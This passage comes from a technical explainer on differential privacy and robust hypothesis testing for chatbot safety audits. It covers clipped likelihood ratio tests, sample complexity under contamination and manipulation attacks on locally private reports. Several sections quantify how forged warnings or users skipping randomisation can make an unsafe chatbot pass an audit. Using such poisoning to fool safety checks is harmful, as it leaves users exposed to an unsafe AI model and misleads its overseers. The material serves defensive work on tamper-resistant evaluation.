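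A smaller ε requires a larger flip distance. At ε = 0.1, a chatbot with 50 harmful replies would pass 35 percent of the time, and keeping the probability of a reversed verdict below 5 percent requires a flip distance of about 60. The mechanism therefore needs the ordinary test to be robust on honest data. The test's verdict on that data must stay the same after changes to at least 60 records, although its verdict on other datasets may depend on a single record.

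The mechanism does not preserve the level α of the ordinary test. At ε = 1, a chatbot with a true harmful-reply rate of 5 percent passes about 6 percent of the time on clean data, compared with about 4 percent before randomisation. A designer who needs a false-pass probability below 5 percent would have to lower the limit, as with Laplace noise.

### Estimates instead of verdicts

The mechanism gives each possible estimate a probability that falls exponentially with the number of records that would have to change to produce it. Asi and colleagues smooth this slightly by counting the changes needed to produce a value close to that estimate, rather than the exact estimate.

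They prove that the result is private for every dataset and accurate on honest data. Suppose the true value is a list of d numbers and the robust estimator never returns anything further than R from zero. If its error stays below λ, with probability at least 1 − β, when an attacker changes up to

2 × ( d × ln(R/λ + 1) + ln(1/β) ) / ε

records, then the private version has an error of at most 4λ with probability at least 1 − 2β. For one number with R = 1, λ = 0.01, β = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 184 records. That is a demanding 18 percent of a dataset of 1,000, but under 0.2 percent of a dataset of 100,000.

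The number of records grows with d because wrong answers vastly outnumber nearly correct ones in high dimensions. Each wrong answer may be very unlikely, but their combined probability can be large unless they require many changes to the data. The theorem also assumes that the robust estimator is deterministic. Asi and colleagues can first convert a randomised estimator into a deterministic one, but this doubles its error and failure probability.

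For problems with one unknown number, the conversion from robust to private estimators is essentially the best possible. Under mild conditions, the smallest error that any ε-private estimator can achieve is within a constant factor of the smallest error that any estimator can achieve when an attacker controls about ln(n)/ε records. The best private estimator and the best robust estimator may be different algorithms. In d dimensions, their errors can still differ by a factor of about d.

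Hopkins and colleagues, in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently found the same conversion. Their theorem requires a limit on the robust estimator's error at every contamination fraction, including 100 percent. No estimator can meet this condition unless the analyst already knows that the true value lies in some bounded range. Approximate differential privacy removes the need for a range, but the robust estimator must satisfy a stricter condition. The estimator may reject datasets that look abnormal, but it must give close estimates for any two datasets it accepts that differ in few enough records, even if neither resembles an honest sample.

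For the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution, this conversion gives a private estimator that needs the fewest possible records, up to a constant factor. For other measures of error, it can require more records than necessary. If only the largest error in any single coordinate matters, the general theorem requires a number of records proportional to d. Hopkins and colleagues reduce the main terms to about d^(2/3) by analysing a particular robust estimator more closely. A separate term proportional to d remains, but it does not grow as the required accuracy increases.

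### Infinitesimal robustness

*Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference* (Avella-Medina, 2018) concludes that differential privacy is a weaker requirement than robustness, which seems to contradict all this. The conclusion differs because the paper uses a different definition, infinitesimal robustness, which requires an estimator's influence function to be bounded. The influence function measures how fast an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data shifts to one value, in the limit of unlimited data.

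Avella-Medina shows how to make estimators with a bounded influence function private by using that function to decide how much noise to add. The same approach gives private versions of the Wald, score and likelihood ratio tests. However, some private estimators have no bounded influence function in the limit, so privacy does not guarantee this kind of robustness.

A mean with a slowly rising clipping limit can be private without being robust to a fixed share of bad records. Suppose the analyst clips every value to between −ln(n) and ln(n). With a million records and ε = 0.1, the limit is 13.8 and the Laplace noise has a scale of less than 0.0003. The estimate is private for every n, and a fixed number of bad records does less damage as the dataset grows. But if the true mean is zero and 1 percent of the records are bad, those records can shift the estimate by about 0.07 with a thousand records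 and 0.14 with a million. The possible shift keeps growing with n, so in the limit the estimator has the same weakness as an ordinary mean. For a safety test, this weakness matters only if the attacker can alter a fixed share of the records rather than a fixed number.

### Running time

The privacy-to-robustness argument does not change the algorithm, so a fast private method remains fast. However, fast private methods often have failure rates too high for the argument to guarantee much robustness. Georgiev and Hopkins show that this is sometimes unavoidable. For example, under a widely held assumption about computation, no fast private method for learning parity functions (rules that depend on whether a sum is odd or even) can be as reliable as slow ones with the same amount of data.

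In the other direction, the inverse sensitivity mechanism has to find the smallest set of changes that would produce each possible answer. For the chatbot's count this is a subtraction, and for the median Dwork and Lei can do a similar calculation in time proportional to n once the data are sorted. In general, though, the mechanism has to search an enormous number of altered datasets. The theorems of Asi and colleagues therefore concern how many records a private estimator needs, and don't supply a practical algorithm. In *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*, Liu, Kong and Oh (2021) likewise set computing time aside to study how much data the problem requires. Their method, a high-dimensional form of propose-test-release, is both private and robust, but it isn't a practical algorithm either.

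Hopkins and colleagues also give a fast version for some problems, which replaces the search with a sum-of-squares relaxation, an easier optimisation problem whose solution still comes with a proof of accuracy. For learning a d-dimensional normal distribution, the method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. It needs about d² records, while earlier private and robust polynomial-time methods needed at least about d^3.5. It is also accurate with very high probability, so it tolerates a nearly optimal fraction of bad records.

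Fast private methods cannot always match slow ones. In *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the same conversion to estimating the average of a normally distributed sample, which one bad record can ordinarily ruin. For n records in d dimensions, privacy adds an error of about d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors, if running time is unlimited. With their fast algorithm, the added error is about d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) n^(3/4)). For a million records in 1,000 dimensions with ε = 1, the added error is about 0.001 without a time limit and 0.0056 with the fast algorithm. They also give evidence, based on a standard heuristic about which problems are hard to compute, that no fast algorithm can do much better when it has to be very reliable.

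Canonne and colleagues use the link between privacy and robustness for their test of whether the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution is zero or at least λ away from zero. The usual test averages the records and rejects if the average is far from zero, but one corrupted record can defeat it even after the analyst removes obvious outliers. By combining a result of Narayanan's on private mean testing with the known conversions, they find how many records the best test needs against an attacker who sees the clean data. Up to logarithmic factors, it is the larger of

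√d/λ² and d × η²/λ⁴.

Ignoring constants, the test needs about 400 clean records with 10,000 dimensions and λ = 0.5. Contamination starts to raise this number at about 5 percent, and at 10 percent the test needs about 1,600 records.

This result gives the number of records a test needs but does not provide a fast test. Narayanan's fast algorithm works only when the contamination fraction is at most about λ/d^(1/4), so Canonne and colleagues designed a separate test whose running time grows with the square of the input size. The conversions also treat attackers the same whether or not they have seen the data, so they cannot be used to show that an attacker who has not seen it is sometimes easier to resist.

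Li and Neykov's *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* studies the same kind of test when the analyst already knows that the mean lies in a certain set, such as an ellipsoid. It uses differential privacy to derive one of its three lower bounds on the smallest mean that any robust test can detect, and it gives a polynomial-time test that comes within logarithmic factors of these bounds.

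## What resistance costs in statistical power

A test that limits the influence of each record usually needs more data to recognise a safe system. Statisticians can calculate the extra amount most precisely for the simplest kind of test, which decides between two fully specified distributions. Real safety tests are rarely so simple, since "at least 5 percent harmful" covers many possible chatbots. But a test that can separate "at least 5 percent" from "at most 3 percent" can also separate exactly 5 percent from exactly 3 percent, so it needs at least as much data as the simple test.

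### The likelihood ratio test

Suppose a chatbot has a safe version with a filter and an unsafe version without one. An auditor sends prompts designed to provoke harm and uses the replies to decide which version is running. The unsafe version gives harmful replies half the time and harmless replies otherwise. The safe version gives harmful replies 40 percent of the time, harmless replies 58 percent of the time, and a warning that the unsafe version never shows 2 percent of the time.

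Write P(x) for the probability of a reply of type x from the safe version and Q(x) for its probability from the unsafe one. The likelihood ratio test adds up

ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

over all the replies and passes the chatbot if the total is high enough. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-pass probability has more power. Here each harmless reply adds 0.15 to the total and each harmful reply subtracts 0.22. A warning adds infinity, because Q is zero.

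On honest data that is correct, since a warning proves that the filter is running. But an attacker who forges a single warning makes the unsafe version pass, whatever the other replies are. A finite ratio can also cause trouble. If the unsafe version showed the warning once in 10,000 replies, each forged warning would add 5.3 and cancel out 24 harmful replies.

*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) describes the same weakness in the sequential form of the test, in which the auditor updates the total as records arrive. Suresh (2020), in *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance*, proves that an arbitrarily small distortion of one distribution can make the likelihood ratio test choose another, even when a few clean records would be enough to tell the two apart.

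### Clipping for robustness and for privacy

The remedy is to clip each record's log-likelihood ratio. Huber proved in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) that clipping with the right limits gives the best possible worst-case performance when the true distribution is only close to P or Q.

The limits follow from what an attacker could do. Suppose the attacker can replace 0.5 percent of the replies. They can make the unsafe version appear to show warnings 0.5 percent of the time, and can cut the safe version's rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. In the worst case, warnings are only three times as common from the safe version, so a warning should add ln 3, or 1.10. Statisticians call the two distributions that result from the most damaging changes "least favourable", and Huber's clipped test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between them.

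More than fifty years later, Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, arrived at almost the same test while looking for a private one. They clip each log-likelihood ratio to between −ε and ε, sometimes with a tighter limit on one side. Changing one record then moves the total by at most 2ε, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2 to the total makes the test ε-private. The chatbot passes if the noisy total is positive. An equivalent version adds no noise and instead passes the chatbot at random, with a probability that rises with the total.

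The table shows how much each reply counts in the chatbot example:

| Test | Harmful | Harmless | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | −0.22 | +0.15 | unlimited |
| Huber, η = 0.1% | −0.22 | +0.15 | +2.94 |
| Huber, η = 0.5% | −0.20 | +0.15 | +1.10 |
| Huber, η = 1% | −0.18 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Private, ε = 1 | −0.18 | +0.15 | +1.00 |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Both methods mainly reduce the weight of warnings, because warnings are the only extreme records. At η = 1 percent or ε = 0.1, a warning, the test's best evidence, counts no more than a harmless reply.

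Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 replies, clips at Huber's limits for η = 0.5 percent and passes the chatbot if the total is at least zero. If an attacker replaces five harmful replies with forged warnings, the unsafe version passes about 0.02 percent of the time. The safe version almost always passes if no one tampers with its replies. Without clipping, a single forged warning would be enough for the unsafe version to pass.

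### Two ways to measure how far apart distributions are

The amount of data a test needs depends on how much P and Q differ, and two measures of that difference matter. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example it is 0.1, because harmful replies make up 40 percent of one distribution and 50 percent of the other. TV is also the smallest share of records that someone must change, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

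The squared Hellinger distance is

H² = sum over all x of ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )².

Some authors halve this sum. The square roots give extra weight to outcomes that are rare under one distribution and absent from the other. In the example, H² is 0.0285. Warnings account for 70 percent of it, although only 2 percent of the safe version's replies are warnings.

On clean data, the best test needs on the order of 1/H² records to keep the sum of its two error probabilities below 10 percent. This number is called the sample complexity. Lowering the target to δ multiplies it by roughly ln(1/δ). Since H² lies between TV² and 2TV, the sample complexity lies between about 1/TV and 1/TV². It is near 1/TV when a rare but decisive kind of record exists, and near 1/TV² when the evidence consists of many slight differences.

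### What privacy costs

Canonne and colleagues prove that the best ε-private test needs, up to a constant factor,

n ≈ 1 / ( ετ + (1 − τ) × H²(P′, Q′) )

records. Here τ is the share of probability that lies beyond the clipping limits, and P′ and Q′ are what remains of the two distributions after removing that share and rescaling. The term ετ measures the evidence from extreme records, each of which now counts for only about ε. The other term measures the evidence from ordinary records. With ε = 1 in the chatbot example, τ is 0.02 and consists entirely of the warnings.

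Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, quote a simpler formula from later work, again up to a constant:

n ≈ 1/H² + 1/D, where D = sum over all x of ( P(x) − Q(x) ) × clipped ln( P(x)/Q(x) ).

Each record separates the two totals by D on average. After n records the totals are nD apart, and this gap has to exceed the noise, whose scale is constant. In the chatbot example, the sampling term 1/H² is 35. The noise term 1/D is 18 at ε = 1, 50 at ε = 0.1 and 500 at ε = 0.01.

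When ε is large, ordinary sampling error dominates, and privacy increases the number of records needed by at most a constant factor. If no log-likelihood ratio exceeds ε, clipping changes nothing. When ε is small, clipping reduces every record to the same weight, the noise dominates, and the test needs about 1/(ε × TV) records, so halving ε doubles the data required. McMillan, Smith and Ullman (2022), in *Instance-Optimal Differentially Private Estimation*, show that this small-ε regime begins once ε falls to about 1/√n.

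For data with only two outcomes, Canonne and colleagues find that the sample complexity is 1/H² + 1/(ε × TV). To tell a chatbot with a harmful-reply rate of 3 percent from one with a rate of 5 percent, the first term is about 380 and the second is about 500 at ε = 0.1. The two terms are equal at about ε = 0.13. Privacy increases the required sample size by a larger factor when the clean test is very efficient. If a safe chatbot never gives a harmful reply and an unsafe one does so in 1 percent of cases, the clean test needs about 100 records and the private test needs about 100/ε.

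A designer who relies on group privacy to withstand r poisoned records has to choose an ε of about 1/r, which makes the noise term r/TV. To guard against 100 poisoned replies in the comparison of 3 and 5 percent, the test needs roughly 5,000 records before counting the sampling term.

### What contamination costs

Huber's theory gives the best robust test but no simple formula for its sample complexity, because the equations that define the clipping limits rarely have a simple solution. Vallinayagam and colleagues looked for such a formula and concluded that there probably isn't one.

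If the contamination fraction η is at most H²/9, the robust test needs the same number of records as the clean test, up to a constant factor. The proof allows this factor to be about 300, but in practice it can be far lower.

Above that range, the cost can rise abruptly. Their example has the same structure as the chatbot with the filter, but with smaller differences. Suppose the safe version gives 49.9 percent harmful replies, 50.08 percent harmless ones and 0.02 percent warnings, while the unsafe version still gives half of each kind and no warnings. Calculating 1/H² for the least favourable distributions gives the approximate number of records required:

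| Contamination fraction η | Records needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.002% | 12,000 |
| 0.005% | 36,000 |
| 0.009% | 600,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,560,000 |
| 0.02% | 2,800,000 |

At η = 0.002 percent, just below H²/9, the test needs about 2.5 times as many records as on clean data. At 0.01 percent it needs over 300 times as many, because an attacker can remove half of the safe version's warnings and forge the same number for the unsafe version. Both versions then show warnings at a rate of 0.01 percent, so the auditor must rely on the slight difference in harmful replies. Further contamination adds little to the number of records needed, because the warnings, which were the best evidence, are already useless.

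The jump in required sample size gets steeper as warnings get rarer. If the safe version shows a warning in one in 500,000 replies and the other differences shrink in proportion, raising η from 0.9 in a million to 1 in a million multiplies the required sample by about 160. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, in the limit, an increase in η that is negligible relative to η can raise the sample complexity from nearly 1/η to 1/η². This can happen even if the unsafe version sometimes shows warnings, as long as it shows them less often than the safe one.

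This instability has limits. As long as η is at most a quarter of the total variation distance (TV), the sample complexity never exceeds about 1/TV², so the worst jump is quadratic. Increasing η by up to η²/8 can't cause a jump, but at η = 1 percent that is one additional poisoned record in 80,000, and no auditor will know η that precisely. When attackers add or replace records, it is an open question whether increases between about η² and η^(3/2) can cause jumps.

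The results also hold, with η rescaled by a factor close to 1, against an attacker who reads the whole dataset before choosing which records to replace. They assume that the attacker may try to make safe systems fail as well as unsafe ones pass. An attacker who only wants false passes will forge warnings but not delete them, and in the table's example warnings would then lose their value at 0.02 percent instead of 0.01. Vallinayagam and colleagues leave the general case of unequal contamination open.

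### Misjudging the contamination

If the auditor knows only that η lies between two values, the best worst-case test is Huber's test for the higher value. An auditor who overestimates η therefore collects more data than necessary but keeps the guarantee. In the table's example, an auditor who allows for 0.01 percent when the true value is 0.005 percent collects about 43 times as many records as needed.

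Underestimating η can be much worse. Suppose the auditor collects 100,000 replies and sets the clipping limits for five poisoned records, or 0.005 percent. Each warning then adds 1.10 to the total, each harmful reply subtracts 0.0018, and each harmless one adds 0.0016. Without poisoning, the safe version passes more than 99 percent of the time. The unsafe version practically never passes with five forged warnings, but it passes about 94 percent of the time with ten.

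Collecting more data at the same contamination fraction makes this worse. With ten forged warnings per 100,000 replies, the unsafe version's average score per reply is slightly above zero, so its total keeps growing and a false pass becomes almost certain. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that an underestimate can cause such a complete failure even if it is arbitrarily small relative to η. If one reply in 500,000 contained a warning, an underestimate of 10 percent would be enough, although the auditor would need billions of replies before the test failed reliably.

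### Why privacy has no such jumps

The sample complexity of private tests changes smoothly with ε. Halving ε never requires much more than twice the data, because an auditor can collect twice as many records and run the old test on a random half of them. Private tests can also be converted into robust ones and back with only constant-factor losses. If the two properties are equivalent, it seems that the sample complexity of robust tests should change smoothly too.

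Vallinayagam and colleagues resolve the paradox by pointing out that the conversions preserve nε, where n is the number of records in the dataset. An ε-private test withstands about 1/ε poisoned records whatever the size of the dataset, so its robustness to a given fraction of poisoned records depends on nε. Doubling the data and testing a random half halves ε, which leaves nε unchanged. The test withstands twice as many poisoned records, but the fraction it withstands stays the same because the dataset is also twice as large.

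They demonstrate this with an example from Canonne and colleagues. One distribution gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 0, 50 and 50 percent. The other gives them with probabilities 0.2, 50.9 and 48.9 percent. An auditor can count only A, which takes about 1,000/ε records, or count A and B together, which takes about 10,000 + 100/ε. The better of the two is optimal, up to a constant:

| ε | Records needed, n | Poisoned records withstood, 1/ε | Fraction withstood, 1/(nε) |
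|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 110,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of records an auditor needs rises gradually as ε falls, but the fraction of poisoned records the test can withstand does not. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 takes ten times as much data and does not increase that fraction. Lowering it again to 0.01 increases the fraction fivefold for only twice the data. Withstanding 0.1 percent takes about 1,000 records, while withstanding a few times as much takes well over 10,000. When the distributions differ less, the number of records needed can jump a hundredfold or more.

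The conversions lose constant factors, so this argument can establish a jump only when η changes by a constant factor. Finding the jumps caused by tiny changes required direct calculation. These small-change jumps rule out any general procedure that turns a test robust to η into one robust to 1.01η using a constant factor more data. Subsampling provides such a procedure for privacy.

### What fixed clipping loses

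A test can be optimal "up to a constant factor" and still need three times as many records as necessary. *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (Chen, Pasupathy and Awan, 2026) compares tests by asymptotic relative efficiency, which takes constants into account. An efficiency of 0.5 means a test eventually needs twice as many records as the best non-private test to reach the same low error probability.

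Clipping at fixed limits provably brings the efficiency below 1 whenever it erases real distinctions between records. If the limit is 5, records with likelihood ratios of 10 and 1,000 look identical, and no later calculation can recover the difference. The loss doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. This result applies to the private test of Canonne and colleagues, whose limits are the same for every dataset size.

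Chen and colleagues avoid the loss by letting the data set the limits:

1. Find a lower and an upper limit close to the smallest and largest log-likelihood ratios in the data. A binary search does this privately by counting the records below a midpoint, adding noise to the count and keeping one half of the range.
2. Clip every log-likelihood ratio to these limits.
3. Average the clipped values and add normal noise in proportion to the distance between the limits, divided by n.
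4. Compare the result with a critical value that keeps false rejections at the chosen level. In their experiments, they simulate data from the null hypothesis to find the p-value.

The search uses only a small share of the privacy budget. As n grows, the share of records that the test clips falls towards zero, and the noise shrinks roughly as 1/n, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. The test's efficiency therefore approaches 1. The proof requires the log-likelihood ratios to have a continuous distribution without very heavy tails, so it doesn't cover the chatbot's three kinds of reply.

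The team also extended the method to one-sided questions, such as whether a mean exceeds zero, which are closer to real safety tests. In simulations with 100 to 3,200 records and a 5 percent significance level, their test for a positive normal mean had more power than the other private tests at 200 records or more. With 100 records, a private Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had slightly more power. In a two-sided test on logistic data, their method came close to the power of the non-private test from about 800 records.

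All of this concerns honest data, and the gain may reduce resistance to poisoning. The test is Gaussian private, so group privacy still protects it against a small number of poisoned records. But an attacker who can insert a larger number of extreme records than the search is designed to skip can push the limits outwards, and the forged records then have more influence. Fixed limits prevent this because they don't depend on the data, which is also why they lose efficiency on clean data.

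### When r is uncertain

An evaluator who can't determine r should set the test for the highest plausible value, because the only harm in overestimating r is that the test needs more data than necessary. Before collecting data, they should calculate the required sample size for several values of r, as in the table of contamination fractions. If the required size rises steeply within the plausible range, most of the evidence comes from a rare kind of record, and the evaluator needs enough data for the test to work without those records.

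They can also check those rare records individually. The safe version gives warnings in 0.02 percent of replies, or about 20 in 100,000, and someone could reproduce each one by resending its prompt several times to a copy of the chatbot that the developer can't alter. This may take less work than collecting over a million more replies, but it doesn't detect warnings that an attacker has deleted.

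If contamination is probably very low, the evaluator can use a test that requires no estimate of r. Vallinayagam and colleagues average the score

( √P(x) − √Q(x) ) / ( √P(x) + √Q(x) )

over all the records and compare the result with the midpoint of its expected values under P and Q. The score always lies between −1 and 1, so changing r records moves the average by at most 2r/n. The expected values are exactly H² apart. The test therefore works for any η up to H²/8 and needs only a constant factor more data than the best clean test. In the original chatbot example, with 2 percent warnings, it withstands three poisoned replies in 1,000. Suresh uses a similar score without the square roots. In simulations that mixed in data centred at 100 when the two hypotheses were means of 0 and 0.2, that test held up while the likelihood ratio test failed.

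If contamination could be higher, the safest choice is to count how many records favour the safe hypothesis and ignore how strongly each record favours either one. This is Scheffé's test, and the ordinary audit that counts harmful replies is one example. It needs about 1/TV² records, up to a constant, where TV is the total variation distance, for every η up to TV/4. For the chatbot with 0.02 percent warnings, that means on the order of a million replies even if nobody has tampered with them. In return, a small error in the estimate of r cannot suddenly make the sample too small or the verdict wrong.

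## Why adding noise at each data source makes manipulation easier

The private tests described so far use central privacy, in which a trusted party holds the raw records, computes a statistic and adds noise once. Under local privacy, each contributor randomises their own record and sends only the result, called a report, so they don't have to trust anyone with their raw data. Google and Apple have collected data from people's devices in this way. A developer could do the same to ask users about harmful replies without learning what any particular user saw. But local privacy makes the results much easier to manipulate, and the problem gets worse as the privacy gets stronger.

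### Randomised response

Suppose 1,000 users each know whether a chatbot gave them a harmful reply. With randomised response, each user reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. The share of true reports is 73 percent at ε = 1 but only 52.5 percent at ε = 0.1, so a single report at the lower setting is barely more informative than a coin flip.

At ε = 0.1, the share of "harmful" reports rises only from 47.5 to 52.5 percent as the true share rises from 0 to 100 percent. The analyst therefore has to stretch this narrow range back to full size:

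estimated share = ( share of "harmful" reports − 1/(e^ε + 1) ) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The last factor is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. It makes the estimate correct on average, but it also multiplies the influence of each report, including those from a dishonest user who skips the randomisation and always sends "harmless".

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 users are dishonest, and all 10 really received a harmful reply. The table shows how far they can lower the estimated share of harmful replies, in percentage points:

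| Attack | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the reply, then randomise honestly (on average) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Skip the randomisation and send "harmless" (on average) | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Change 10 reports that had come out as "harmful" | 2.2 | 20.0 |

Even users who received harmless replies can distort the result by reporting "harmless" without randomising. If 10 of them do this, the estimate falls by 0.6 points at ε = 1 and 9.5 points at ε = 0.1, because the analyst's correction assumes that some of them would have reported "harmful".

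With only 1,000 users, the randomisation in honest users' reports causes even larger errors, with a standard deviation of about 3 points at ε = 1 and 32 points at ε = 0.1. Collecting more reports reduces this noise but not the effect of a fixed share of dishonest users. With a million users and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1 point, but 1 percent of users can still lower the estimate by 10.5 points.

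Suppose a developer collects reports from 100,000 users at ε = 1 and passes the chatbot if the estimated share of harmful replies is below 4.49 percent. A chatbot with a true rate of 5 percent passes 5 percent of the time. An attacker controls 1,000 users but doesn't know what replies they received. If these users all claim "harmless" and randomise honestly, the false-pass probability rises only to 7 percent, because most of them had harmless replies anyway. If they skip the randomisation and send "harmless" directly, it rises to 65 percent. With raw records, an attacker who chose blindly could achieve very little, but local noise removes that protection.

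### The limit for every local protocol

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that no other protocol for yes-or-no data avoids the problem, provided that each user sends a single message without further interaction. Their attacker picks r of the n users at random and has them all send the same answer. If half of all replies are harmful, the manipulated reports can then look like honest reports from a population in which the share is higher by about

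(1/ε) × ( 1/√n + r/n ).

The 1/√n term is the usual error from local privacy, and the r/n term is the error from manipulation, which becomes the larger of the two when r exceeds about √n.

The proof first covers randomised response, then extends the attack to every other protocol. Any ε-private way to report one yes-or-no answer is equivalent to running randomised response and then processing its output without looking at the true answer again. The attacker can therefore choose the output of randomised response and process it in the same way.

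### More categories

Manipulation can do more damage when users choose among several categories, such as types of harm. Cheu and colleagues show that with d categories, an attacker who controls r of n users can shift the whole distribution by about r√d/(εn), apart from a logarithmic factor, while users who only lie about their data can shift it by r/n. With 100 categories, the attack is about 10 times as powerful as lying when ε = 1 and 100 times as powerful when ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants, 1 percent of users could hide the true distribution completely when ε = 0.1.

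The square root comes from splitting the categories into two random halves. A private report reveals very little about which half contains the user's category, so this fact is much more strongly protected, with a privacy parameter of about ε/√d. The attack on yes-or-no data then applies with ε/√d in place of ε.

How much a forger can distort the results also depends on the protocol. In one of the best protocols, a public random draw assigns each user a plus or minus sign for every category, and the user sends the sign for their own category through randomised response. A forger can send only one of two messages, and the public signs determine how it affects each category. If users instead draw the signs themselves and send the whole list, the protocol is just as accurate when everyone is honest. But a forger can then choose all d signs, which increases the possible distortion from about r√d/(εn)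 to rd/(εn), or tenfold for 100 categories.

An attacker may care about only one category. Suppose there are ten types of harm, and each user is somewhat more likely to report the true type than any other. At ε = 0.1, a forged report adds as much to its chosen category as 87 honest users who belong there. With the public signs, it adds the same amount as 20 such users. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) extends these attacks to rankings, which could distort a list of the most common harms.

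### Tests on manipulated reports

*Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* (Acharya, Sun and Zhang, 2021) studies tests of whether data come from a known distribution. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a chatbot's mix of replies still matches that of an approved version. The attacker in this paper is stronger than the one in the earlier paper because the attacker sees all the reports before choosing which to change.

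If the attacker controls a fraction η of the raw records, a test with enough data can detect differences of about η in total variation distance. Under local privacy, the smallest detectable difference is about the larger of

√d/(ε√n) and η√d/ε.

With 100 categories, 10 million reports and 1 percent contamination, the smallest detectable difference is on the order of 0.01 for raw data and 0.1 for local reports at ε = 1. For local reports at ε = 0.1, it is on the order of 1, so the test can't reliably detect any difference.

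The proof counts how many reports an attacker must change to make two distributions look alike. Because private reports depend only weakly on the data, very different distributions produce similar reports, and a few changes can hide the difference. Acharya and colleagues find a similar weakness when users send short messages without any privacy requirement. If each message is a single bit and there are d categories, the attacker's effect is about η√(d/2), or about 7η for 100 categories. Any method that removes most of the information from each report can create this weakness.

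### False data and forged reports

None of this contradicts the central guarantee that r changed records can raise the probability of a pass by at most a factor of e^(rε). A locally private protocol also satisfies this guarantee if every contributor randomises honestly. At ε = 0.1, ten users who lie about their replies but randomise honestly can therefore raise the probability of a pass by at most a factor of 2.7.

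The local guarantee limits how much an honest report reveals about the data behind it, but not what a dishonest user can send. In randomised response, an honest user sends any given answer with probability at least 1/(e^ε + 1). A user who always sends that answer can therefore multiply the probability of a pass by up to e^ε + 1, which is above 2 however small ε is. For ten forgers at ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,700 instead of 2.7.

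In *On robustness and local differential privacy*, Li, Berrett and Yu (2022) study the case where some records are false but every contributor randomises honestly. To decide between two distributions, they combine Scheffé's test with randomised response, so each contributor sends a randomised vote for the distribution their record favours. They prove that this is essentially the best private test under such contamination. The share of false records that makes the decision impossible is the same at every ε. With stronger privacy, the test needs more contributors, but a false record does not gain influence.

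### Hospitals that pool their data

In federated systems, organisations keep their own records and share only summaries. An attacker who compromises one organisation may control its whole batch of records. Larger batches reduce the damage when honest sources resemble one another, as Kamath and colleagues found for people who each contribute many samples.

Local noise weakens this advantage. *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Chhor and Sentenac, 2022) considers hospitals that randomise each patient's record separately, while an attacker replaces whole batches of reports. Chhor and Sentenac find that m private reports from a hospital are only about as informative as mε²/d raw records, where d is the number of categories. With ten categories and 1,000 patients, that is 100 records at ε = 1 and one record at ε = 0.1. The methods an analyst would use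 without an attacker no longer work well, but the paper gives a robust polynomial-time algorithm.

Each hospital can instead add noise once to a summary of all its records. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, analyse this arrangement for K hospitals with m patients each, where each hospital's data may be corrupt with probability η. If patients' values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the estimated mean is, up to logarithmic factors, the largest of

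1/√(mK), 1/(mε√K) and η/√m.

Sampling, privacy and contamination each contribute an error. With 1,000 hospitals, 1,000 patients in each, ε = 0.1 and η = 5 percent, the sampling error is about 0.001, the privacy error about 0.0003 and the contamination error about 0.0016. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the privacy error to 0.003 but leaves the contamination error unchanged.

The method uses half the hospitals to estimate the mean roughly. Each hospital in the other half clips its own average to a short interval around that estimate, adds noise and sends the result to a central server. The server averages these results.

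Privacy noise and contamination can interact when data sources differ in size. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have 100 patients each, another 100 million contributors have one record each, and the privacy requirement is ε = 0.01 for every source. The error is about 0.01 with 10 percent contamination alone, about 0.01 with the privacy requirement alone, and about 0.03 with both. Using individual contributors' records is better for limiting the error from privacy noise, but using hospitals' records is better for limiting the error from contamination. Ng and colleagues show that when both matter, using the hospitals alone is close to optimal, although they hold only 0.1 percent of the records.

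These results assume that corrupt hospitals still clip their averages and add the noise correctly. They cover a hospital with miscoded or forged patient records, but not one that makes up the number it sends. Since the final step is an average, a single made-up number could shift the estimate by any amount unless the server checks or clips what it receives.

### Enforcing the randomisation

A cryptographic protocol can force contributors to randomise honestly. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, adapt several local protocols in this way. For randomised response that is truthful three times in four, the procedure works roughly as follows:

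1. The user fills four slots, three with the true answer and one with the opposite, in random order, and encrypts them.
2. The collector opens one slot. The encryption hides the other three from the collector, and hides the collector's choice from the user.
3. The user proves that every slot holds a valid answer and that the answers appear in the right proportions, without revealing which is which.

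The user can still lie about the true answer, but can't control which slot the collector opens. In the earlier example with 100,000 users, enforcing the randomisation would reduce the false-pass probability under attack from 65 to 7 percent. The extra communication grows with the number of slots, and probabilities that aren't simple fractions need more slots.

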